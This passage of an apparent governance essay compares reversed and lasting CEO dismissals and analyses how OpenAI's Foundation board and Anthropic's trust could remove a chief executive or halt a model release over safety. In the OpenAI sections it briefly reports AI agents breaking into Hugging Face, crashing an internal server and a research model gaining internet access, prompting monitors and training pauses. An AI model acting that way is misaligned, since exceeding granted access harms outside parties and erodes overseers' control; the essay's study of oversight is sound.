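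Professors, students and alumni demanded Sullivan's return. The faculty senate declared no confidence in the board, most of the deans asked for her reinstatement, and donors threatened to stop giving. At least one well-known computer scientist resigned. Sullivan's resignation was not due to take effect until August, so she was still president and could defend her record in a speech to the board while a crowd waited outside.

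The board still tried to continue, and in a meeting that ran past two in the morning it chose Carl Zeithaml, the dean of the university's McIntire School of Commerce, as interim president. Kington resigned that day. Zeithaml stepped back from the job a few days later, leaving the board without a successor the faculty might accept. The governor then warned the members that he would ask all of them to resign if they didn't settle the matter by June 26. That day they voted unanimously to keep Sullivan, 16 days after announcing her departure.

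Money explains this revolt less well than it explains OpenAI's. The professors had no shares to sell, and no employer had offered to hire the whole faculty. They objected to losing a president they liked through a process they considered secretive. Many had tenure, so they could protest with little risk to their jobs.

Dragas kept her seat after the failed attempt because the governor reappointed her. Sullivan stayed until 2018. The accreditor put the university on warning for a year over how the board had behaved.

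### Market Basket in 2014 and 2025

Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, had 71 stores and about 25,000 employees in 2014. Arthur S. Demoulas's side of the family owned 50.5% of the shares, and his cousin, Arthur T. Demoulas, was chief executive. The two sides had fought for decades over how much profit to pay to the family and how much to spend on staff and low prices. In June 2014 the board, which Arthur S.'s side controlled, dismissed Arthur T.

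The chain's employees had no union, but managers and warehouse workers organised a revolt within weeks. Drivers stopped delivering fresh food. Customers shopped elsewhere and taped those receipts to the chain's windows, and sales reportedly fell by around 90%. The board appointed two co-chief executives, but they could not restock the stores. Many store managers stayed at work and openly supported the protest.

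In late August, with the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire helping to negotiate, Arthur S.'s side agreed to sell its shares to Arthur T. and his sisters for more than $1.5 billion. Arthur T. returned at once, because of the sale rather than a simple change of mind by the board. The protesters had made the company less valuable to the owners who wanted him gone, and he was ready to buy them out. OpenAI's employees could not have brought their chief executive back in quite the same way, because nobody can buy control of a charity.

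Eleven years later the board tried again. By then Arthur T. owned about 28% of the company, and his three sisters, who supported the directors, owned about 60%. In May 2025 the board suspended him, two of his children and several other executives. It said he had resisted its oversight and was planning another work stoppage, which he denied. It hired a law firm to investigate, and in July the company fired two of the managers who had led the 2014 revolt. After mediation failed, the board dismissed Arthur T. in September.

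Some employees and customers protested, but the stores stayed open and stocked. The finance chief, Donald Mulligan, ran the company as interim chief executive. The board asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm that the dismissal was valid. By the time the case went to trial in December 2025, Arthur T. had been out of his office for more than six months.

The two attempts are close to a controlled comparison because the company, the executive and much of the workforce were the same, but several other things had changed at once. The majority owners did not want to sell, the people best placed to organise a stoppage had gone, and the board had spent three months showing staff that the company could run without Arthur T. Suspending him before dismissing him may have helped most with showing this, because it gave employees who feared for their bonuses or the low prices time to see whether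 anything got worse.

Firing the organisers would be troubling for an AI company's board to copy. The people best able to lead a revolt there may be senior researchers whom the company needs, and some of them may be the ones warning about safety.

### Uber

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and ran it until June 2017. That year Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment there, which led to two outside investigations. Uber fired more than 20 employees. It also faced a federal inquiry into software it had used to evade regulators, and a lawsuit accusing it of using trade secrets stolen from Waymo, Google's self-driving car company.

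The board could not easily have dismissed Kalanick, because he and his allies held shares with extra votes and he had the right to fill three board seats. Five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, went to him directly. On June 20, two Benchmark partners met him at a hotel in Chicago and gave him a letter demanding that he resign. The five investors held about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to force him out, but he agreed to resign after hours of argument and phone calls.

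More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 14,000 employees, about 7%, signed a petition to bring Travis Kalanick back. But the investors who had asked him to leave were also the ones who would have had to fund his return. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and needed more of their money, or at least their cooperation in raising it from others.

Kalanick kept his board seat and tried to regain influence. Benchmark sued him in August over the three seats, and in September he filled two of them without consulting the other directors. The dispute ended after he and the board agreed to an investment by the Japanese group SoftBank that also abolished the extra votes. He left the board at the end of 2019, after selling nearly all his shares.

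Uber had no chief executive for more than two months after Kalanick resigned. A committee of 14 executives ran the company until the board hired Dara Khosrowshahi from Expedia. A chief executive's removal can therefore last without a successor in place, at least if the company's funders support it.

Replacing Kalanick with Khosrowshahi did not fix safety in Uber's self-driving car project, though Kalanick had left over other matters. In March 2018, seven months after Khosrowshahi's appointment, one of the project's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators later blamed the safety driver's inattention and criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. A new chief executive inherits the old one's projects and engineers, so directors who dismiss someone over safety still have to check how the successor manages them.

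### Nvidia

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and Jensen Huang, its co-founder, had led it for 33 years. *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson, 2026) recounts that on October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence had linked Huang to Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom some officials suspected of working for China's security ministry. The two are not related. No public evidence has shown that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, and China has dismissed the allegations.

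In September 2024 Norfolk Southern's board fired its chief executive, Alan Shaw, after an investigation found that he had violated company policy by having a consensual relationship with the company's chief legal officer. The board made the finance chief, Mark George, chief executive. The company said Shaw's departure was unrelated to its performance.

The chairman of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, told analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily. But Tian and two Yale colleagues say in their commentary *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (2026) that the directors had pressed him to go. Jones reportedly told employees that the board had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor", very close to what OpenAI's directors said about Altman. The conflicting accounts show why researchers struggle to separate forced departures from voluntary ones.

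Nvidia's directors looked much more secure than OpenAI's. All ten had accepted Huang's resignation. The public knew roughly what he had done, and he had admitted some of it. The interim chief executive had worked with him for years, and on November 17 she reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. On the same call, Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but six days later it voted unanimously to do so.

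Scribner (2026), in *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value from its peak as the scandal around Huang unfolded. When he returned, the shares opened 33% higher, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Based on the reported prices, that rise was worth around $900 billion, thousands of times the minimum cost of replacing a chief executive in Taylor's model.

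The jump overstates how much investors valued Huang. That same morning, President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, so investors were also reacting to a lower risk of prosecution. Even a fraction of $900 billion would have put enormous pressure on directors who answer to stockholders.

A petition for Huang's return also drew more than 180,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, and The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* reports that thousands of employees wanted him back. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Paul Graham, founder of the startup incubator Y Combinator, as writing that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake except the board, whose members were "not in tech". Unlike OpenAI's staff, Nvidia's employees do not seem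 to have threatened to leave together.

Trump had first suggested Apple's Tim Cook as Huang's replacement, but he soon changed his mind. He told CNBC that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly". The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026) cites a report that he phoned in to a board meeting. Trump declined to confirm the call but said, "Basically, I was represented at the board." His administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and his Justice Department was investigating the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips there, so the directors had reason to take his views seriously even if he never threatened them.

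Nvidia said the directors had met with Huang several times and were satisfied that he had been candid, and that input from senior levels of the government had made them confident his return posed no national security risk. Directors can reasonably ask the government about intelligence matters, since they can't gather intelligence themselves. But the government's assurances are less reliable when the president wants a particular answer, and the board's own investigators had not finished their work.

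Few people saw the reversal coming. Dan Ives, a stock analyst who is usually enthusiastic about Nvidia, said on November 15 that he saw "no chance" of Huang's return. On November 23 he said the board "had no choice". Tian and colleagues note in their commentary that more than $11 million had changed hands in prediction markets on related questions, and that the odds flipped within minutes of the announcement. If analysts and traders could not predict whether a dismissal would last another week, directors should not be very confident in their own prediction before they dismiss a chief executive.

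Governance experts questioned the directors' independence. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, found that Jones and two others had served since 1993, and that the lead independent director used to chair Nvidia's longtime law firm. The directors' ties to Huang explain his reinstatement less well than the pressure that followed his dismissal, because the same people had dismissed him 12 days earlier. Long service may still have made them reluctant to act against him.

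On December 4 an investor, Rob Jennis, sued the directors in Delaware. He alleges that the board found that Huang had lied to it for a year, then reinstated him without explanation before completing its investigation. He argues in the complaint, quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026), that such a board "has shown that it will not act against him". The directors will probably rely on the business judgment rule, and they can point to the share price as evidence that they served the stockholders. A charity's directors could not defend themselves with the share price, because raising it does not by itself advance a charitable purpose.

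The directors did keep some new controls. A committee of independent directors now oversees national security and export rules, the investigation is continuing, and Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. As at OpenAI in 2024, the chief executive returned to a company with more formal supervision. It is unclear whether the directors will use the new controls, since both Huang and his staff have seen them back down.

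### Which dismissals held

The table puts these cases beside OpenAI's. It counts Kalanick's and Huang's resignations as dismissals because both men left under pressure.

| Case | Who held the votes | Grounds and evidence | Who could retaliate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia, 2012 | Board that the governor appoints | General worries about strategy | Faculty, donors, governor | Reversed after 16 days |
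| Market Basket, 2014 | Relatives with 50.5% of shares | Family dispute over money | Staff, customers | Reversed after nine weeks |
| Uber, 2017 | Kalanick and his allies | Outside investigations, public scandals | A minority of staff | Held |
| Boeing, 2019 | Directors | Two crashes, a grounded fleet | Hardly anyone | Held |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Four of six directors | Secret complaints, mostly from one executive | Staff, Microsoft, investors | Reversed within a week |
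| Market Basket, 2025 | Sisters with about 60% of shares | Resisting oversight; outside investigation | Staff, customers | Still in force at the trial that December |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Ten directors | Huang's admissions; unfinished investigation | Investors, president, staff | Reversed after 12 days |

A voting majority did not determine whether a removal lasted. In all four cases where the removal was reversed, the board or owners had a clear majority when they acted. The investors who removed Kalanick lacked one, yet he did not return as chief executive.

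A public explanation seems to help. The scandals at Boeing and Uber were widely known, while OpenAI's directors and Virginia's board gave reasons too vague for anyone to defend. But Nvidia's reversal shows that an explanation is not always enough. People knew what Huang had done, and many wanted him back anyway. A capable stand-in was not enough for Nvidia either, and Uber managed for two months without one.

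The attitude of the people who control the money fits all seven cases better. Boeing's investors welcomed Muilenburg's departure, Uber's investors demanded Kalanick's, and Market Basket's majority owners supported the board in 2025. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back, and Nvidia's investors sold their shares. In 2014, Market Basket's customers shopped elsewhere until the majority owners sold their stake. Virginia's board had no investors, but it depended on donors, and the governor could replace its members.

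Even a perfect fit is weak evidence with only seven cases. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the outcome, and each case has an even chance of having it. Of the 128 ways it could be distributed across the cases, two separate the successes from the failures perfectly, one in each direction, so the chance of a perfect fit is 1 in 64. Someone who considers 20 unrelated features of this kind has about a 27% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. It is also easy to describe the investors' attitude in a way that fits the result once it is known.

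Most of these cases are also famous because the leader came back, so the four reversals out of seven can't be used to estimate how often dismissals fail. Jenter and Kanaan's 875 forced departures are a better guide to the ordinary case, and a reversal within weeks is rare enough to make national news. Dismissals over dishonesty or misconduct normally last too. Tian and colleagues list Mark Hurd, whom HP pushed out in 2010 over expense reports that concealed a relationship with a contractor, and Harry Stonecipher, whom Boeing removed in 2005 over an affair; neither returned.

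Still, a safety-based dismissal at an AI company is probably much less likely to hold than the dismissal of a chief executive in general, though seven cases are too few to show by how much. Most boards dismiss executives whom investors already consider failures, so they face little resistance. The leaders who came back in these cases were popular, and the three who ran companies were also succeeding commercially when they lost their jobs. A safety-based removal is likely to look more like theirs, particularly if the directors act before anything has visibly gone wrong.

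## Who can dismiss OpenAI's chief executive now

In November 2023 four people removed Sam Altman by signing a document. Today at least six would have to agree, and they might have to remove some of their colleagues first. When OpenAI restructured on October 28, 2025, its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, stopped managing the business directly. OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, now runs it. The Group's own board employs Altman, and the Foundation's board chooses the Group's directors.

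### The Foundation's stake and its special shares

The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold stock to new investors. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September. At the company's $852 billion valuation, a stake of that size would be about 23%.

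The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which only it holds, so its control doesn't depend on the percentage of the company it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The Foundation keeps these powers until its own board decides to give up the shares.

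Other stockholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote, and the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote and it votes 23% of the shares against removal, about 87% of the other shares would have to be in favour. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors therefore can't use this power to reinstate a dismissed chief executive, but they could remove up to three of the company's nine directors within a year for dismissing one.

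### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. California's agreement is a signed contract that ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it.

Several of the commitments protect the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets, amend the corporate governance guidelines or create new shares that vote on directors. The last requirement prevents investors from getting around Class N by having the company issue a rival class. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a cut in its own rights.

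Dismissing a chief executive needs no approval from either state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the replacement of several directors at once. Directors planning a dismissal would want legal advice first on whether it does.

The two states also changed what OpenAI Group's directors may consider. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. They can't weigh stockholders' returns, which directors of other public benefit corporations balance with other interests.

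It is unclear whether a vote to dismiss the chief executive counts as a safety issue. The California agreement applies the rule to every decision of the Safety and Security Committee but doesn't otherwise define its scope, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how it interprets the wording. If Altman told the directors that a model had passed a test it had failed, a vote to dismiss him for that would very likely qualify, but a vote over a general pattern of dishonesty might not. Such a pattern was the complaint in 2023, and the board's public statement didn't mention safety. Directors who want the rule's protection should therefore state the safety concern in their resolution.

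Directors can still consider money when it affects the mission. A laboratory that can't pay for computing power can't do much to make AI benefit humanity, and OpenAI's executives made a similar argument in 2023. A director could honestly vote to keep a chief executive because investors would leave if he were dismissed, as long as the director was worried about the mission and not the investors' returns.

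### The directors

The Foundation has 11 directors. Nine also sit on the company's board: Altman, the chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo remains. Vélez and Vince, who both come from banking and finance, joined in July 2026.

The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. Kolter chairs the SSC. The agreements require the SSC's chair to stay off the company's board, and they gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would also stay off it.

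Christiano filled that place on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and also joined the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself as a government adviser from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

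In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thinks developers should slow down when necessary. Few people with these views have had a vote on the board of a leading AI company.

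Christiano's appointment also reduced the number of directors from the company's board needed for a majority of the Foundation's board. When the Foundation had eight directors, a majority was five, so Kolter would have needed four directors who sit on both boards. The arrival of Vélez and Vince raised the majority to six, and Kolter would have needed five of these overlapping directors. With Christiano there are 11 directors and a majority is still six, but he and Kolter would need only four overlapping directors to join them.

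### From a warning to a new chief executive

Suppose an employee tells the SSC that Altman has misreported a safety test to the directors. As the committee's chair, Kolter receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are sent about safety. He can therefore check part of the claim himself by comparing what Altman told them with the test results.

The SSC can investigate and stop the model's release, but it can't dismiss anyone. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the committee had four members after the restructuring. If none of them has left, Christiano is the fifth and three of the five are overlapping directors, so a majority would need at least one of those three.

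Kolter would next take the matter to the Foundation's full board. If the board follows Delaware's default rule and everyone attends, six of the 11 directors must vote for a dismissal. Altman is a full member, and nothing in the agreements bars him from voting on his own dismissal. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy might, but OpenAI has not disclosed its details. Excluding him would not change the number of votes needed, since a majority of the other 10 directors is also six.

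The company's board must then carry out the dismissal. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) cites an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, for the two-thirds rule on this vote. If the rule counts only nonemployee directors, Altman has no vote and six of the other eight directors must agree.

Schizer's own example doesn't quite fit that rule. He reportedly said, when the company's board had seven voting members, that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to stay. That is correct if dismissal required two thirds of all seven. If only the six nonemployees counted, Altman would have needed three of them. With nine directors, both readings require six votes for dismissal, and these would have to come from the other eight directors because Altman would presumably vote no.

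The smallest possible majority at the Foundation could consist of Kolter, Christiano and four directors who also sit on the company's board. Those four would be two votes short of the two thirds needed on the company's board. The Foundation could replace two of the directors who refuse, which would give it six votes out of eight. It could also remove those two and leave their seats empty, since four of the remaining six is exactly two thirds. Leaving the seats empty would be quicker because nobody would have to find two people willing to join a board during a dispute. The Foundation could not give the seats to Kolter and Christiano, because the agreements require two of its directors to stay off the company's board.

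| Step | Who votes | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the release | SSC | 3 of 5, if it has five members |
| Decide that the chief executive should go | Foundation's board | 6 of 11 |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Company's nonemployee directors | 6 of 8 |
| Remove company directors who refuse | Foundation's board | 6 of 11 |
| Appoint a successor | Company's board | 5 of 9, or fewer if seats are empty |

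Altman would remain on the company's board after losing his job and could vote on his successor. The Foundation can remove him from that board with the same six votes. Whether he keeps his seat on the Foundation's own board depends on its bylaws.

The two-thirds rule can slow six determined Foundation directors but can't stop them. Removing two colleagues from the company's board would reveal that the directors were divided and give staff and investors more time to organise. Organisers who already had six votes on the company's board could avoid this, so they would probably want six of the eight outside directors who sit on both boards, plus Kolter and Christiano. Eight people would then have to keep the secret, twice as many as in 2023.

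Altman is better protected on paper than he was in 2023, when only Greg Brockman sided with him and he was one vote short of blocking his removal. He would now need five allies to block a majority at the Foundation, but he starts with eight colleagues who also sit on the company's board and who joined or stayed after he returned.

### Halting a release

The power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) over model releases is much narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees those decisions.

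The Safety and Security Committee can overrule a decision to release a model by requiring further safeguards or stopping the release, even when the model's measured risk is below the framework's limits. It cannot order a release that the chief executive opposes.

The California agreement also promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, to be set out in a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has not published that contract. The wording matters because a release that needs the committee's approval has to wait for its review to finish, whereas a release the committee can only object to goes ahead if the committee fails to act in time.

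The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and that its requests for more data had delayed others, according to the trial transcript cited by Not For Private Gain. He said nobody had pushed back. The testimony doesn't show how long the delays lasted or how serious the concerns were, and a company may be far more willing to accept a short delay than to cancel a major product.

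A halt should still be easier to use than a dismissal, because the committee doesn't need a successor, nobody loses a job or has to choose a side, and the directors can reverse the order once the problem is fixed. In the earlier calculation, directors had to be 50% sure of their concern before attempting a dismissal with a one-in-five chance of lasting. Suppose a halt does 1 unit of harm instead of the dismissal's 10, prevents 20 units instead of 100, and has a 90% chance of holding. The committee then needs to be only about 6% sure, since 1 / (0.9 × 20) is 0.056.

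But halting a release doesn't help much if the problem is the chief executive's honesty. The SSC can only stop a model it knows to be dangerous, and it would still rely on the company that the chief executive runs for its information. Halting releases also doesn't prevent accidents during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the models involved. The SSC's remit does cover development, so it could have required safeguards at that stage if it had known of the danger.

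A halt could also make a dismissal easier to justify. If the chief executive ignored a written order from the committee, the directors could show employees a specific breach they would understand, which the 2023 board never managed to do.

The committee may lack the staff to use its powers well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But the California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the directors could insist on their own technical team without Altman's permission.

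### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

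On August 18 the company disclosed that it had also paused some training for two weeks after that break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new rules announced with the disclosure. Automated monitors are to alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test. No director takes part in this, and a part-time board could hardly meet within an hour. Directors could check afterwards whether the teams had followed the rules and whether an executive had pressed them not to.

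OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies at a staff meeting in September. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI later set out its revised controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

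During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such documentation would be useful to the SSC because a director could request it for a particular run and have an outside expert look for gaps, instead of waiting for an executive's summary.

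The board's role in these events is unknown. No public account shows the SSC or the Foundation's board ordering or requesting either pause. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious agent activity linked it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. Either the SSC heard about this at the time and had a chance to step in, or OpenAI's reporting to its directors still has some of the weaknesses that Helen Toner complained of in 2023.

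Toner welcomed the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the same article, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, employees may have done more than the directors to bring about the pause.

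The pauses make a dismissal less likely in the near term, since directors have less reason to remove a chief executive who stops dangerous work with or without being asked. But the pauses are poor evidence of what would happen if the directors wanted to stop work and Altman didn't.

### Overlapping directors

The main criticism of the 2025 structure is that the Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, calls the Foundation's board "overwhelmingly conflicted" and argues that OpenAI met only the minimum requirements for nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain similarly argued in 2025 that if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors is "effectively meaningless".

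Some of the directors also have business reasons to want a stable OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy its services. Taylor runs Sierra, a startup that partners with OpenAI, and D'Angelo holds equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. If these ties kept all four from voting against Altman, the other four overlapping outside directors would all have to join Kolter and Christiano to make six votes. But a business tie doesn't settle how a person votes, and D'Angelo has already voted to dismiss Altman once.

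Even a director who serves only the Foundation has to weigh the financial effects of a dismissal. Almost all of the Foundation's money is in the company, so a dismissal that halved the company's value would cost the charity nearly $100 billion it could have spent on its mission. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the SSC favour speed.

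OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance", and this argument has some merit for a dismissal. Directors who sit on both boards hear the evidence once and don't have to persuade a second group to act on it. Separate boards would be more independent, but the company's directors might then routinely resist the Foundation. Most of these problems would be avoided if the Foundation's board had six directors who aren't on the company's board, instead of the current two, because those six could form a majority on their own.

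People who think the 2025 terms are strong are usually comparing them with OpenAI's first proposal. In December 2024, OpenAI planned for the company to run itself while the nonprofit funded health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over Altman's job than any other minority stockholder. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who studied OpenAI's earlier structure, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms offer stronger protection than such proposals. But she added that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" with so many directors on both boards.

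The new terms make it harder to dismiss the chief executive than in 2023, when the old board could end Altman's employment itself by a simple majority, with no second vote. They provide stronger control over releases, because the SSC now has powers that the company has promised two attorneys general it will respect. The attorneys general could in principle also go to court if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission. California is already investigating the Hugging Face incident.

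Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the events of November 2023 could in theory happen again, but that Altman had made this "extremely unlikely" because he had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. It was published before the agreements and before Christiano joined. The vote count has since become slightly more favourable to a dismissal, but most of the voters are the same.

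Their position could change again if OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would survive the listing. The Foundation would have to consent to any cut in its Class N rights, so the same 11 directors, including Altman, would decide.

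## How Anthropic's trust could bring about a dismissal

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) hold a single share that lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, the Class T directors. Only the board, not the trustees, can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees sit apart from the board, and Amodei has no vote among them, whereas Sam Altman has a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would have to decide to remove him.

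The trustees would therefore need four directors willing to vote for a dismissal. They could try to persuade the Class T directors in office and replace any who refused. The trustees could not give these directors orders, because Class T directors owe the company the same duties as the other three, including the duty to balance stockholders' interests against the public's. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's IPO filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but given the limits stated in the filing, it would have to do so through the directors it chooses.

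### The trustees and what they know

The trust had four trustees in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A fifth position was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

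The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice requirement means that the trustees could not secretly recruit a colleague who favoured a dismissal, though it does not give the committee a veto.

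Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders. Advising gives trustees a reason to talk to executives regularly. Anthropic must also warn trustees before certain transactions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the flotation. These warnings would help trustees stop a sale but would not reveal that an executive had misreported a safety test.

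To learn of a safety problem, the trustees would probably depend on the directors they have chosen. KSL reports that two of these directors, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust therefore elected, and can replace, the people best placed to hear of such a problem. But they are also outside directors who get most of their information from the company's managers, and the trustees are one step further from that information.

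### Five classes of stock

Anthropic went public on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). It sold Class A shares to the public, which carry one vote each. The other four classes divide the rest of the voting power and the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
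| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders decide those seats through their single Class F share. Before the flotation, ordinary stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The flotation didn't change the trust's four seats, but it gave the founders the votes to decide Razavi's seat too.

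A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the Class F share. It lapses once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days, and the founders can also give it up ten years after the company goes public.

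After that, Class A stockholders would elect the three directors, and the whole board would move to staggered three-year terms. Unless Anthropic's charter preserves the trust's right to remove its directors without cause, the trustees might then have to wait up to three years to replace one who opposed a dismissal.

### Counting to four

If the board follows Delaware's default rule and all seven directors attend, dismissing the chief executive takes four votes. Four Class T directors voting together could do it even if both Amodeis and Razavi objected. Owning stock would not give the founders or anyone else a vote on the dismissal.

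The trust had only three of its four directors on the board in late October. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, was serving with Liddell and Narasimhan, and the fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. The three Class T directors would have needed a fourth vote from one of the Amodeis or Razavi. Razavi is the most likely of these, since she is neither a founder nor a relative, but the founders could later vote her off the board for it.

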